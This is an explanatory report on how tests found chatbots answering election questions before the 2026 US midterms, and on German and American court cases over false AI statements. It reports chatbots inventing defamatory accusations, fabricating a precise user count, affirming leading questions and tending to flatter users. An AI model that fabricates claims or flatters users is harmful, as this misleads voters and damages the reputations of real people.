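If a wrong note does appear, raters can at least change their minds, and the note will disappear. DiResta reports that Musk has promised direct messages to users who interacted with a post that later received a note. X could also message people who saw a note that it has since withdrawn.

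It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a missing note. Under the current rule, nobody has a duty to make one appear, and each participant can blame someone else. The writers wrote accurate notes, the raters gave honest opinions, and the algorithm did what X designed it to do. But X chose that design, and chose to show readers nothing when raters deadlock. It could instead tell them that contributors have proposed corrections but disagree, and link to the county's results page, without deciding who was right. Partisans might then file notes against every true post they disliked to make it look disputed, so X would have to limit these notices to claims that an official record can settle, such as vote totals and deadlines, which would have covered the Pratt rumour on the first night.

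## What tests of chatbots found before the 2026 US midterms

The errors about Boston and Los Angeles became known because people posted the answers publicly. Most chatbot answers are private, so cases like these cannot show how often chatbots give wrong answers about elections. Before the midterms of 3 November 2026, several organisations asked the main chatbots standard questions and graded the replies. The organisations' headline failure rates range from 0% to 90%, mostly because they asked about different things and defined failure differently.

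### Questions about how to vote

In early 2024 chatbots often gave wrong answers about voting. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Llama 2, a Meta model, told Californians they could vote by text message, which is illegal everywhere in the United States. It also invented a service called "Vote by Text", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024).

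States United found far fewer errors in ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked how to register in six states and when each state's primary and general elections were. They checked the answers against official state websites and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281 answers and 6.9% of Google's 216. In January and February 2026, they asked a wider set of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no errors in 402 responses.

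At least 79 of the 402 responses behind that zero were bare lists of links that Google had begun to show in place of summaries, with nine words of text and no claim that could be wrong. The researchers also recorded omissions separately from errors. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and a voter reading one of those answers could not tell that a name was missing. Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still file, accounted for much of that figure.

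The most detailed test came from the research organisation ISD. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the free default models of six companies in June 2026. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states, 15 about voting rules and 5 built on false or misleading claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses.

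For the questions on voting rules, the researchers first wrote out full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts assigned the grades:

| Grade | Definition | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Current, correct and sufficient for the question | 71% |
| Incomplete | The core is right, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or lose a ballot | 16% |
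| Outdated | Presents old rules or dates as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the official answer or invents a requirement | 6% |

ISD concludes that 12% of the answers, those that were outdated or inaccurate, could meaningfully mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because by ISD's own definition some of the incomplete answers could too. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, mainly because the models left out more exceptions and deadlines.

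Many of the mistakes involved rules that had changed recently. Each of the six models, in at least one language, wrongly told Pennsylvanians that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself get a mail ballot rejected. A court had ended that rule in 2025. In Arizona, five of the six said voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature that officials could not match, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days. The deadline for the November election was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who trusted the chatbot might have waited until Tuesday the 10th.

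The models also gave better answers to narrow questions than to broad ones. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. The models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when the researchers asked about this rule directly, but in only 4 of 36 when they asked broader questions about voting by mail. A test made up of narrow questions would overstate how well the models inform voters, because a voter who has never heard of a rule cannot ask about it.

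### Claims of fraud

Chatbots did much better at rejecting familiar conspiracy theories. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026, and all six disputed every theory. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the researchers took false claims from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. They posed as sympathetic users and kept pressing after the first reply.

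Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected worse results because chatbots tend to agree with their users. In an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), he says the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism but still gave the facts. He thinks this may persuade suspicious people better than a blunt correction.

The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had broken links or misleading citations, so about a sixth must have had both. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Someone who already believes in fraud might use such an error to dismiss the whole answer.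 Many of the bad links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so not all of them were chatbot errors.

ISD's results on fraud claims were similar. The models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish. They affirmed the claim in 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the rest were ambiguous, especially those from Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini. A language model graded the responses, and analysts checked a 5% sample. On average, that sample would include about 0.5 of the 11 affirmations, so the check provides little evidence about whether the grader missed others.

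The models handled specific allegations about past elections better than broader worries about voting machines or noncitizen voting. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about North Carolina ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots). A hedged answer may have been partly right, because officials there threw out a 2018 congressional result over illegally handled absentee ballots.

Norden and the ISD researchers disagree somewhat about what these results mean for new rumours. Norden expects chatbots to cope fairly well because fraud stories reuse the same themes, such as ballots that suddenly appear after the polls close. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the models rely on published fact-checks of old claims and may do worse with new or very local ones. The Los Angeles primary supports ISD's view, because the Spencer Pratt rumour had a familiar theme but a new number, and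 Grok at first called the result anomalous.

The Brennan Center used AI tools to generate fake evidence of fraud, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to include information about origin in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. The chatbots still failed when the researchers repeated the test after the law took effect. A chatbot may therefore reject a fraud theory in text but still confirm a fake photograph that seems to prove it.

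### How one test reached 90%

In May 2026, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots with the help of outside experts, published results from more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The questions covered subjects from healthcare to foreign affairs. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

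An answer could fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing an outlet controlled by a foreign state, even if all its facts were right, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% of all the election answers failed only because of bias or sources. Those criteria depend more on the grader's judgment. Automated judges, calibrated to match the experts' evaluations, did the grading at scale, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*.

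Even the 36% depends on how much each answer covers, because one wrong date was enough to count. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's factual statements are wrong and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that an answer contains at least one is then:

- 1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6% for an answer with 3 statements
- 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% for an answer with 20 statements

The same chatbot could therefore look excellent in a test about registration deadlines and bad in one about the causes of a close result.

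| Test | Subject | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Elections | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| Forum AI | Elections | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Brennan Center | Fraud theories | Factual error or bad citation | 50% |
| Brennan Center | Fraud theories | Endorsing the theory | 0% |
| ISD | Voting rules, in English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| ISD | Voting rules, in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
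| ISD | False or misleading claims, in English | Affirming the claim | 1% |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates | Factual error | 0% |

The choice of model also matters. Forum AI's and ISD's tests covered different subjects, but ChatGPT did best in both, Gemini came second, and Claude and Grok were well behind.

| Chatbot | Accurate and complete on voting rules (ISD, English) | At least one factual error, all subjects (Forum AI) |
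|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini | 84% | 25% |
| Grok | 66% | 43% |
| Claude | 64% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 64% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark | 61% | Not tested |

ISD warns that its comparisons are only indicative, because it asked each question once and a chatbot's answers can vary. Claude and Grok are too close to rank, but the gap between them and ChatGPT is probably real because it appears in both tests. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes and controversies, so its figures are likely worse than a national average.

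### The companies' objections

AI companies often reply that researchers tested the wrong product. Full Fact received two such replies to a test that included AI-generated images and claims about wars. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience. It also objected that the researchers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the study used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and X did not respond.

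These objections are partly valid. ISD also used a programming interface for five of its six models, and acknowledges that the consumer versions may have different instructions and election safeguards. It adds that its results may not fully reflect the partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic have with Democracy Works. But States United used the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's search, so the objection doesn't apply to its findings about missing candidates and missing links to state websites.

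Voters can also encounter models meant for developers. In 2024 Meta dismissed the finding about voting by text, saying Llama 2 was "a model for developers". The Los Angeles Times article pointed out that public chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, were using it.

There may also be no typical user experience to test. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that three researchers studying how chatbots answer voters consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If a company thinks outsiders have tested the wrong version, running the same questions on its consumer product and publishing all the answers would be a stronger reply than a statement to the press.

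### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

Most of these tests graded whole answers, but a fact-checker has to reach a verdict on a specific claim. The Stanford test measured how well 15 models do this, and *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

The researchers used claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked it to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not Enough Information". The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and are all older than those in ISD's test.

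The main score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each rating it combines precision (how many of the claims that a model gave this rating also got it from PolitiFact) with recall (how many of the claims that PolitiFact gave this rating the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model rates 100 claims "Half True" and PolitiFact gave that rating to 40 of them and to 80 claims overall, the model's precision for that rating is 0.40 (40 of 100), its recall is 0.50 (40 of 80), and its F1 is about 0.44. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, each counted equally, so a model cannot score well by calling everything false.

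Standard models given only the claim scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions designed to reason longer before answering did not consistently do better. Those that improved gained an average of only 0.06, and one of Google's scored slightly worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a source.

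The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. The best score rose to 0.90, and the models' scores improved by 233% on average. They conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information and can reason well enough once they have it.

The experiment cannot fully support that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries, they included the one for the claim being checked 98% of the time, so a model could score very highly by copying the rating from the matching summary. The web search results have the same problem, since GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. A better test of judgment would give the model the documents that PolitiFact's reporters used, without their article or verdict.

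Many old rumours return, and copying an existing fact-check is still useful then, if the chatbot reliably finds a careful one and reports it accurately. But the results provide little evidence about how chatbots handle a new claim that nobody has checked yet, and DeVerna and colleagues list this "breaking news problem" among their study's limitations.

### What agreement with a fact-checker proves

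The test scores an AI by its agreement with PolitiFact's ratings, which can be wrong. If a fact-checker's true-or-false ratings were right 90% of the time, a perfect AI would agree with 90% of them. An AI that copied every rating, including the mistakes, would agree with 100% and so rank above the perfect AI.

More generally, if the AI is right with probability a, the label is right with probability r, and their errors are unrelated, then on true-or-false claims:

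expected agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

An AI that is right 95% of the time would score only 86% against the imaginary fact-checker. If the AI and the fact-checker tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same news reports, the AI's score rises even though it is no more accurate.

PolitiFact's six-point scale makes the problem harder. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly False" because they give different weight to missing context. The three fact-checkers in Renault and colleagues' study agreed only 59.3% of the time. A score of 0.90 is probably higher than independent fact-checkers would get if compared with each other, which also suggests that the models were repeating PolitiFact's published ratings. For elections, a test should report separately how often a model rates a claim true when the fact-checker rated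 it false, since confusing two neighbouring ratings is much less serious.

A high score for agreeing with PolitiFact also won't persuade people who share Mark Zuckerberg's view that fact-checkers are politically biased, because they will think the model has learned that bias. DeVerna and colleagues found that versions of GPT with search mostly cited highly reliable sources with left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data. They could not tell whether this was due to the model, the search engine, or the fact that many of the most reliable outlets have left-leaning audiences.

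Tests of voting rules largely avoid this dispute because the answer is in a statute or court ruling. Researchers can likewise check answers about vote totals and polling hours against official records. For claims that need more judgment, they could collect ratings from fact-checkers with different political reputations and score the models mainly on claims where the fact-checkers agree. This would leave out many of the most disputed claims, but a single score on those would mean little.

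### What wrong verdicts do to readers

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on whether people believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in 2024 by the same four researchers, reported an experiment in which a model correctly identified most false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They became less likely to believe true headlines that the model wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false headlines when it was unsure.

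In a more recent and more encouraging experiment by Renault and colleagues, AI fact-checks worked about as well as professional ones. The two results are compatible if readers tend to follow the verdict whether or not it is right. In that case, a more accurate model helps readers more, but its remaining errors still mislead them.

The finding about unsure answers is especially relevant to a disputed count, when a chatbot should often say that nobody knows yet. Some readers may take that as a hint that a rumour may be true. A chatbot can reduce this risk by adding what officials have confirmed and when they will publish more.

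### What a test can hold a company to

Tests like ISD's are most useful to officials when the law settles the answer. The five secretaries of state who complained about Grok in 2024 had screenshots of one false answer. Arizona's officials can now show that five companies' models gave the wrong signature deadline, and cite the law that sets the right one. They could ask each company to fix the error by a certain date, then ask the chatbots the same question again in both languages and in several wordings. A company whose chatbot still gave the old deadline could not claim that the answer was uncertain or that nobody had reported the error.

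A company could also commit to a maximum error rate on a public list of such questions and repeat the test after every change to its model. The list would have to be long. By a common rule of thumb, if a test of n independent answers finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. States United found no errors in its second round, but that round had at most 323 responses with any explanatory text, so the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or nearly 10,000 wrong answers per million questions. The uncertainty is even greater because the researchers asked the same few questions many times.

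Holding a company to a standard is much harder when the news is still developing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing chatbots on such news. Over two weeks in February, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC News reports from the same day. The best were right more than 90% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but lost 11–13% when answering in their own words. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* adds that the chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. "Why did Pratt get none of the 24,000 new votes?" is a question of this kind.

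Even that test used facts that the BBC had already reported. During a live count there may be no reliable report, and the right verdict may be "undecided". Existing benchmarks give models little credit for recognising this. DeVerna and colleagues allowed the answer "Not Enough Information" but left it out of the main score because PolitiFact has no equivalent rating. A company training its model to score well on this measure would have no reason to teach it when to abstain.

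New fakes also appear after researchers have written their questions. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. ISD had finished its testing four months earlier. To learn how chatbots handle such a claim, researchers would have to question them within hours of its appearance, while voters are asking too.

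## Court rulings on false AI statements in Germany and the United States

Arizona's officials can prove that five companies' models gave the wrong signature deadline, but proof of an error does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. Courts must decide whether the law does. The leading cases on false AI statements concern damaged reputations, not elections, and most rest on defamation law. German courts have ordered xAI and Google to stop repeating damaging false statements. In the United States, OpenAI has won one case and Google has failed to get another dismissed.

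### Grok and the campaign group Campact

On 6 August 2025 Grok answered a German user on X with a list of organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaigning group, which Grok said got a large share of its money from the federal government. Grok named its sources only as a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Private donors fund Campact, according to *LG Hamburg*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

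Campact asked Hamburg's regional court for an injunction ordering xAI to stop making the claim. The court granted it on 23 September without an oral hearing, partly because the post was still online (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Under German law, a company is directly liable for a statement it has made its own, even if someone else wrote it. The judges found that xAI had at least made Grok's answers its own by presenting them on an account it runs. They also rejected the argument that people on X discount a post because a machine wrote it. Grok's answers are described as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them extra weight. An operator that advertises its chatbot as truthful therefore makes it harder to argue that users discount the chatbot's posts.

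The burden of proof then decided the case. When a factual claim damages someone's reputation, German courts require the speaker to show that it is true. Calling a political campaign group state-funded casts doubt on its independence, so xAI had to prove the claim. It had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as untrue.

The order is a weak precedent because its reasoning is only nine short paragraphs long, xAI barely contested the facts, and heise reported that the main proceedings were still pending. When heise asked Grok about Campact's funding after the order, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund the organization.

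The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, a machine-written database entry from March 2026, appears to describe the same order against xAI rather than a second judgment. The rulings that extended the law in 2026 involved other companies. On 12 May, the higher regional court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its website chatbot from crediting two doctors with specialist titles they did not hold, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). On 28 May, judges in Munich dealt with Google's search summaries in much more detail.

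### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed a publishing house's name. On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. The system had mixed up the publisher with other businesses, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

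The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 28 May, LG München I (2026) issued an injunction against most of the claims.

Google relied on rulings that protect search engines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine need not check the pages it links to, and has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could run a search engine without that protection, and that people need search engines to find their way around the internet. The Munich judges thought AI Overviews were different because Google's system had written an answer in its own words, under its own headings, and had connected companies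 in ways that none of the cited pages did. They also reasoned that Google could compare its summary with those pages without contacting their authors, and that people can still search the internet without an AI summary.

The judges also saw that the older rules would have left some victims with nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the websites, because none of them had made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed some investigation could not have sued Google either.

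Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. They compared the overview to a front-page headline. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview likewise gave a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

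As in Hamburg, the burden of proof mattered. Google pointed to customers' complaints on review sites, but the judges held that posts by unknown users did not prove the accusations. The operator of a chatbot that relied on anonymous posts about missing ballots would face the same difficulty. Google won on the claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt-collection business, because the judges did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden and the publisher had not disproved it.

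German law does not require fault for an order to stop, so the publisher did not have to show that Google had been careless. The publisher did not ask for damages, which generally require intent or negligence. The judges did not decide whether an operator must check a statement before anyone complains about it, because this publisher had complained.

The ruling is not final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google said it would appeal. In late July, the *Germany* page of Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the injunction as in force and recorded no decision on an appeal.

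Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. *KI Flash* (2026), a briefing by the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes a Berlin ruling of 1 June on AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The judges saw the text as a search format rather than Google's own commercial message because it stayed close to the linked results. That was a trademark case, which involves a different legal test. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court ruled against surgeons who had objected to an overview, finding that the text was not false when read as a whole. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Frankfurt judges accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary. An election summary that closely follows its sources would probably be safer in Germany than one that combines them into a new accusation.

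### What an American plaintiff has to prove

American defamation law varies by state. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements for Delaware.

| Element | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Defamatory character | The statement would harm a person's reputation |
| Publication | Someone other than the plaintiff received it |
| Reference | It is about the plaintiff |
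| Understanding | The recipient would understand that it is defamatory |
| Injury | It caused harm, which Delaware presumes for some kinds of accusation |

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a private answer to a single user may count as "publication" if the court regards the operator as the speaker. The plaintiff must also show that the statement is false, whereas xAI had to prove that its statement about Campact was true.

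The plaintiff must then prove fault. Private individuals and businesses usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Public figures, including senior officials, must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court based the actual malice rule on the First Amendment, so states cannot relax it.

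The actual malice test is hard to apply to a chatbot. When a newspaper prints a false story, a plaintiff can look for an editor who doubted it. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers find it implausible that a language model "knew" its next word was false. The plaintiff has to show that a person at the company who was responsible for the publication knew it was false. Complaints sent to the company are one of the few ways to show this.

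### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, the activist who later cited ChatGPT as evidence against the Los Angeles count, is the plaintiff in the most closely watched American case. He says that Google's AI products repeatedly generated false accusations about him, including that he committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and took part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not claim that any of the accusations are true.

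| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck complains on X about false answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and a Google employee contacts him |
| 8 February 2024 | Google merges Bard into Gemini |
| 22 February 2024 | Starbuck complains on X again |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee tells him she could not help and has resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sends complaints that reach Google's legal department |
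| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI gives the 22 answers he is suing over |
| 22 October 2025 | He sues in Delaware |
| 24 July 2026 | Adams refuses to dismiss the case |

The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff's success is reasonably conceivable, a lower bar than in federal court. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes these rules as unusually permissive.

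Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the false answers. He had described two unnamed people who approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also relied on a statement by the AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its statement. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible that the AI tracked its users and had reported the number correctly.

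The chatbot's number could have been accurate, but probably wasn't, because chatbots normally have no access to records of other people's conversations and language models typically invent oddly exact numbers like this one. Starbuck's lawyers will need Google's records to prove publication. It would be unusual if Google had to hand them over, since operators rarely let outsiders see how often a false answer went out and to whom.

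The same doubt applies to Starbuck's most dramatic evidence of actual malice. He says the AI generated an admission that Google had deliberately built it to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the two sides exchanged evidence. If the chatbot's output only affirmed a leading question, this part of Starbuck's case will fail.

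The complaints are much better evidence. Courts generally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a warning that arrives after a newspaper has gone to print proves little about what its editors knew. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer comes before the next. If the company does nothing about the complaint, its staff may know that the next answer is likely to be false. All 22 answers in the lawsuit came after the letters to Google's legal department.

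Starbuck still has to show that the letters described these particular falsehoods. Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams could say only that they might have done so. Starbuck must also show that the letters reached people responsible for the AI's output. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no such responsibility, because running an AI product is a team effort.

The ruling also left open whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed, for its motion only, that it can. Adams did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers have, or whether the law of Delaware or of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applies. Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough to allege harm under either state's law.

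James Keene's lawsuit in Illinois shows how complaining to a company about one false AI statement may not cover later ones. Keene, an author, says he told Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews falsely said he was serving a life sentence. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI lawsuits, reports that he has now added statements from 2026. One repeats the life sentence claim, but others call him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin", which he also denies. His complaint says Google apologised privately for the original error. The apology helps him show that Google knew the repeated claim was false, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone there knew the newer claims were false.

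Filing a complaint also gives a plaintiff bargaining power. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar false answers, and the two settled in August 2025. According to reports cited by Quinn Emanuel, Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. A political activist thus gained some influence over a widely used chatbot through a private settlement with undisclosed terms, without any court having ruled on whether the chatbot was biased.

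### Walters v. OpenAI and the use of disclaimers

OpenAI won its case in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group, and it added details when the journalist asked for more. Nobody disputed that the accusation was false.

Quinn Emanuel gives several reasons for the result, most of which would have been enough on their own. The judge held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output. The journalist had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had the real complaint, and worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation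 was untrue. The judge also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and did not know about this one. Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages.

Google asked Adams to follow this decision. The judge declined, mainly because the Georgia court had ruled on evidence about what one reader saw and knew, and the Delaware court had no such evidence yet. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false, whereas Starbuck says he had warned Google. Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement.

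Google argued in Illinois in January that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Courts have given several different answers to that argument.

| Case | Can readers' knowledge that AI makes mistakes protect the company? |
|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | Yes, for a reader who had clear warnings and good reason to doubt the answer |
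| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Undecided until there is evidence of who saw which disclaimer |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | Undecided, because it is disputed whether a disclaimer appeared |
| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | No, because Grok presented its answers as based on facts |
| Publishers v. Google (Munich) | No, because the overview was a complete statement in itself |

For election claims, the German view fits the evidence better. Grok's false ballot deadlines spread widely in 2024 despite a disclaimer, and Renault and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI verdicts change beliefs even though few people say they trust them. A specific warning next to the answer, such as "this count is unfinished and I could not open the county's results", shows voters what to doubt, so it deserves more legal weight than a general notice.

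### Section 230

Section 230 protects platforms only for information "provided by another information content provider", so someone defamed by a user on X normally has to sue the user rather than X. Courts have not settled whether the law also protects a company whose AI wrote the words. Volokh and Bambauer say it does not, since nobody else provided the content, while Quinn Emanuel calls the question open. The Starbuck ruling does not resolve it, because Google's motion did not rely on Section 230.

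Volokh and Bambauer's reading follows the text more closely when a chatbot invents an accusation. An operator would have a better argument if the chatbot quoted a candidate's post word for word and attributed it. Many real answers fall between these two, as when a chatbot condenses ten posts about missing ballots into "reports indicate that officials lost ballots". Users wrote the posts, but the chatbot wrote the summary and left out that all ten relied on the same screenshot.

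The law could split responsibility for a single falsehood. If Grok defames someone and a user posts a screenshot of the answer, xAI might be liable for writing it while X keeps its protection for hosting the user's post. Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes AI falsehoods may also be sued. But Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so a person who only passed the screenshot on might have a defence.

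### An official accused of destroying ballots

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a rumour two days after a close election. It replies, "Ellen Marsh, the county's election director, destroyed 4,000 ballots." Marsh is an invented official, and in this example she destroyed no ballots.

In the United States, Marsh can easily meet most of the elements of defamation. The answer names her, accuses her of a serious crime, and has reached at least one other person. Fault is harder to prove. She would almost certainly count as a public official, so she must prove actual malice, and she probably can't for the first false answer because no one at the company had heard of her.

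Marsh should therefore write to the operator at once, quoting the exact answer and attaching the records that account for the ballots. If the chatbot repeats the accusation a week later, she can argue that people at the company knew it was false. She would still have to find the repeated accusation, which might be in a stranger's private chat.

Even this argument is weaker while the count is contested. If her opponents say the records are fake and officials have not finished reviewing the count, the operator can reply that it did not know whom to believe. Her position improves once the result is certified, because the operator can no longer easily say that the matter is open.

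German law would treat Marsh much better. She could ask for a court order to stop the statement without proving fault, and the operator would have to show that she destroyed ballots. When nobody can yet establish the facts, the party with the burden of proof loses, so Marsh would probably win in Germany and lose in the United States on the same evidence. But an official who really had destroyed ballots could also use the German rule to silence a chatbot that reported this correctly before anyone could prove it. An answer that attributed the accusation to its source and included the official's denial would be safer for the operator and more useful to the voter.

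Neither system is fast enough to protect the count itself. Los Angeles County needed 24 days to certify the primary.

| Case | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Campact v. xAI | From Grok's post to the injunction | 48 |
| Publishers v. Google | From the first documented overview to the injunction | 128 |
| Starbuck v. Google | From the first of the 22 answers to the refusal to dismiss | 344 |

A German court could act faster if a plaintiff asked for an order within days and the judges thought the case urgent enough. In the United States, judges rarely forbid speech before a full trial, so a lawsuit would mostly compensate Marsh afterwards and deter future errors.

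A private business might do better in court than Marsh. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River can point to customers who cancelled contracts. A small printing company wrongly blamed in a chatbot's answer for faulty ballots could make a similar case, and might have to prove only negligence.

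### A rigged count and no plaintiff

If the chatbot instead replied, "The count in this county was rigged," that claim could do more damage than the accusation against Marsh, because voters who believed it would consider the whole result worthless. But there may be nobody who can sue over it.

The missing element is a reference to the plaintiff. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that created the actual malice rule, the Supreme Court held that criticism of a government body does not become libel of the official in charge. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Alabama, had sued over an advertisement that criticised the police he supervised but did not name him. Marsh might make a similar argument, that everyone knows who runs the county's elections, but the *Sullivan* ruling would count against it. The county cannot sue in its own name either, since American government bodies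 generally cannot bring libel claims.

Other people have even weaker cases:

- The winning candidate could sue if the answer said or clearly implied that the candidate's campaign did the rigging, but it says nothing about who did.
- A voting-machine company could sue if the answer blamed its machines. Dominion sued Fox News in the same Delaware court over such claims about 2020, and Adams cites that case repeatedly.
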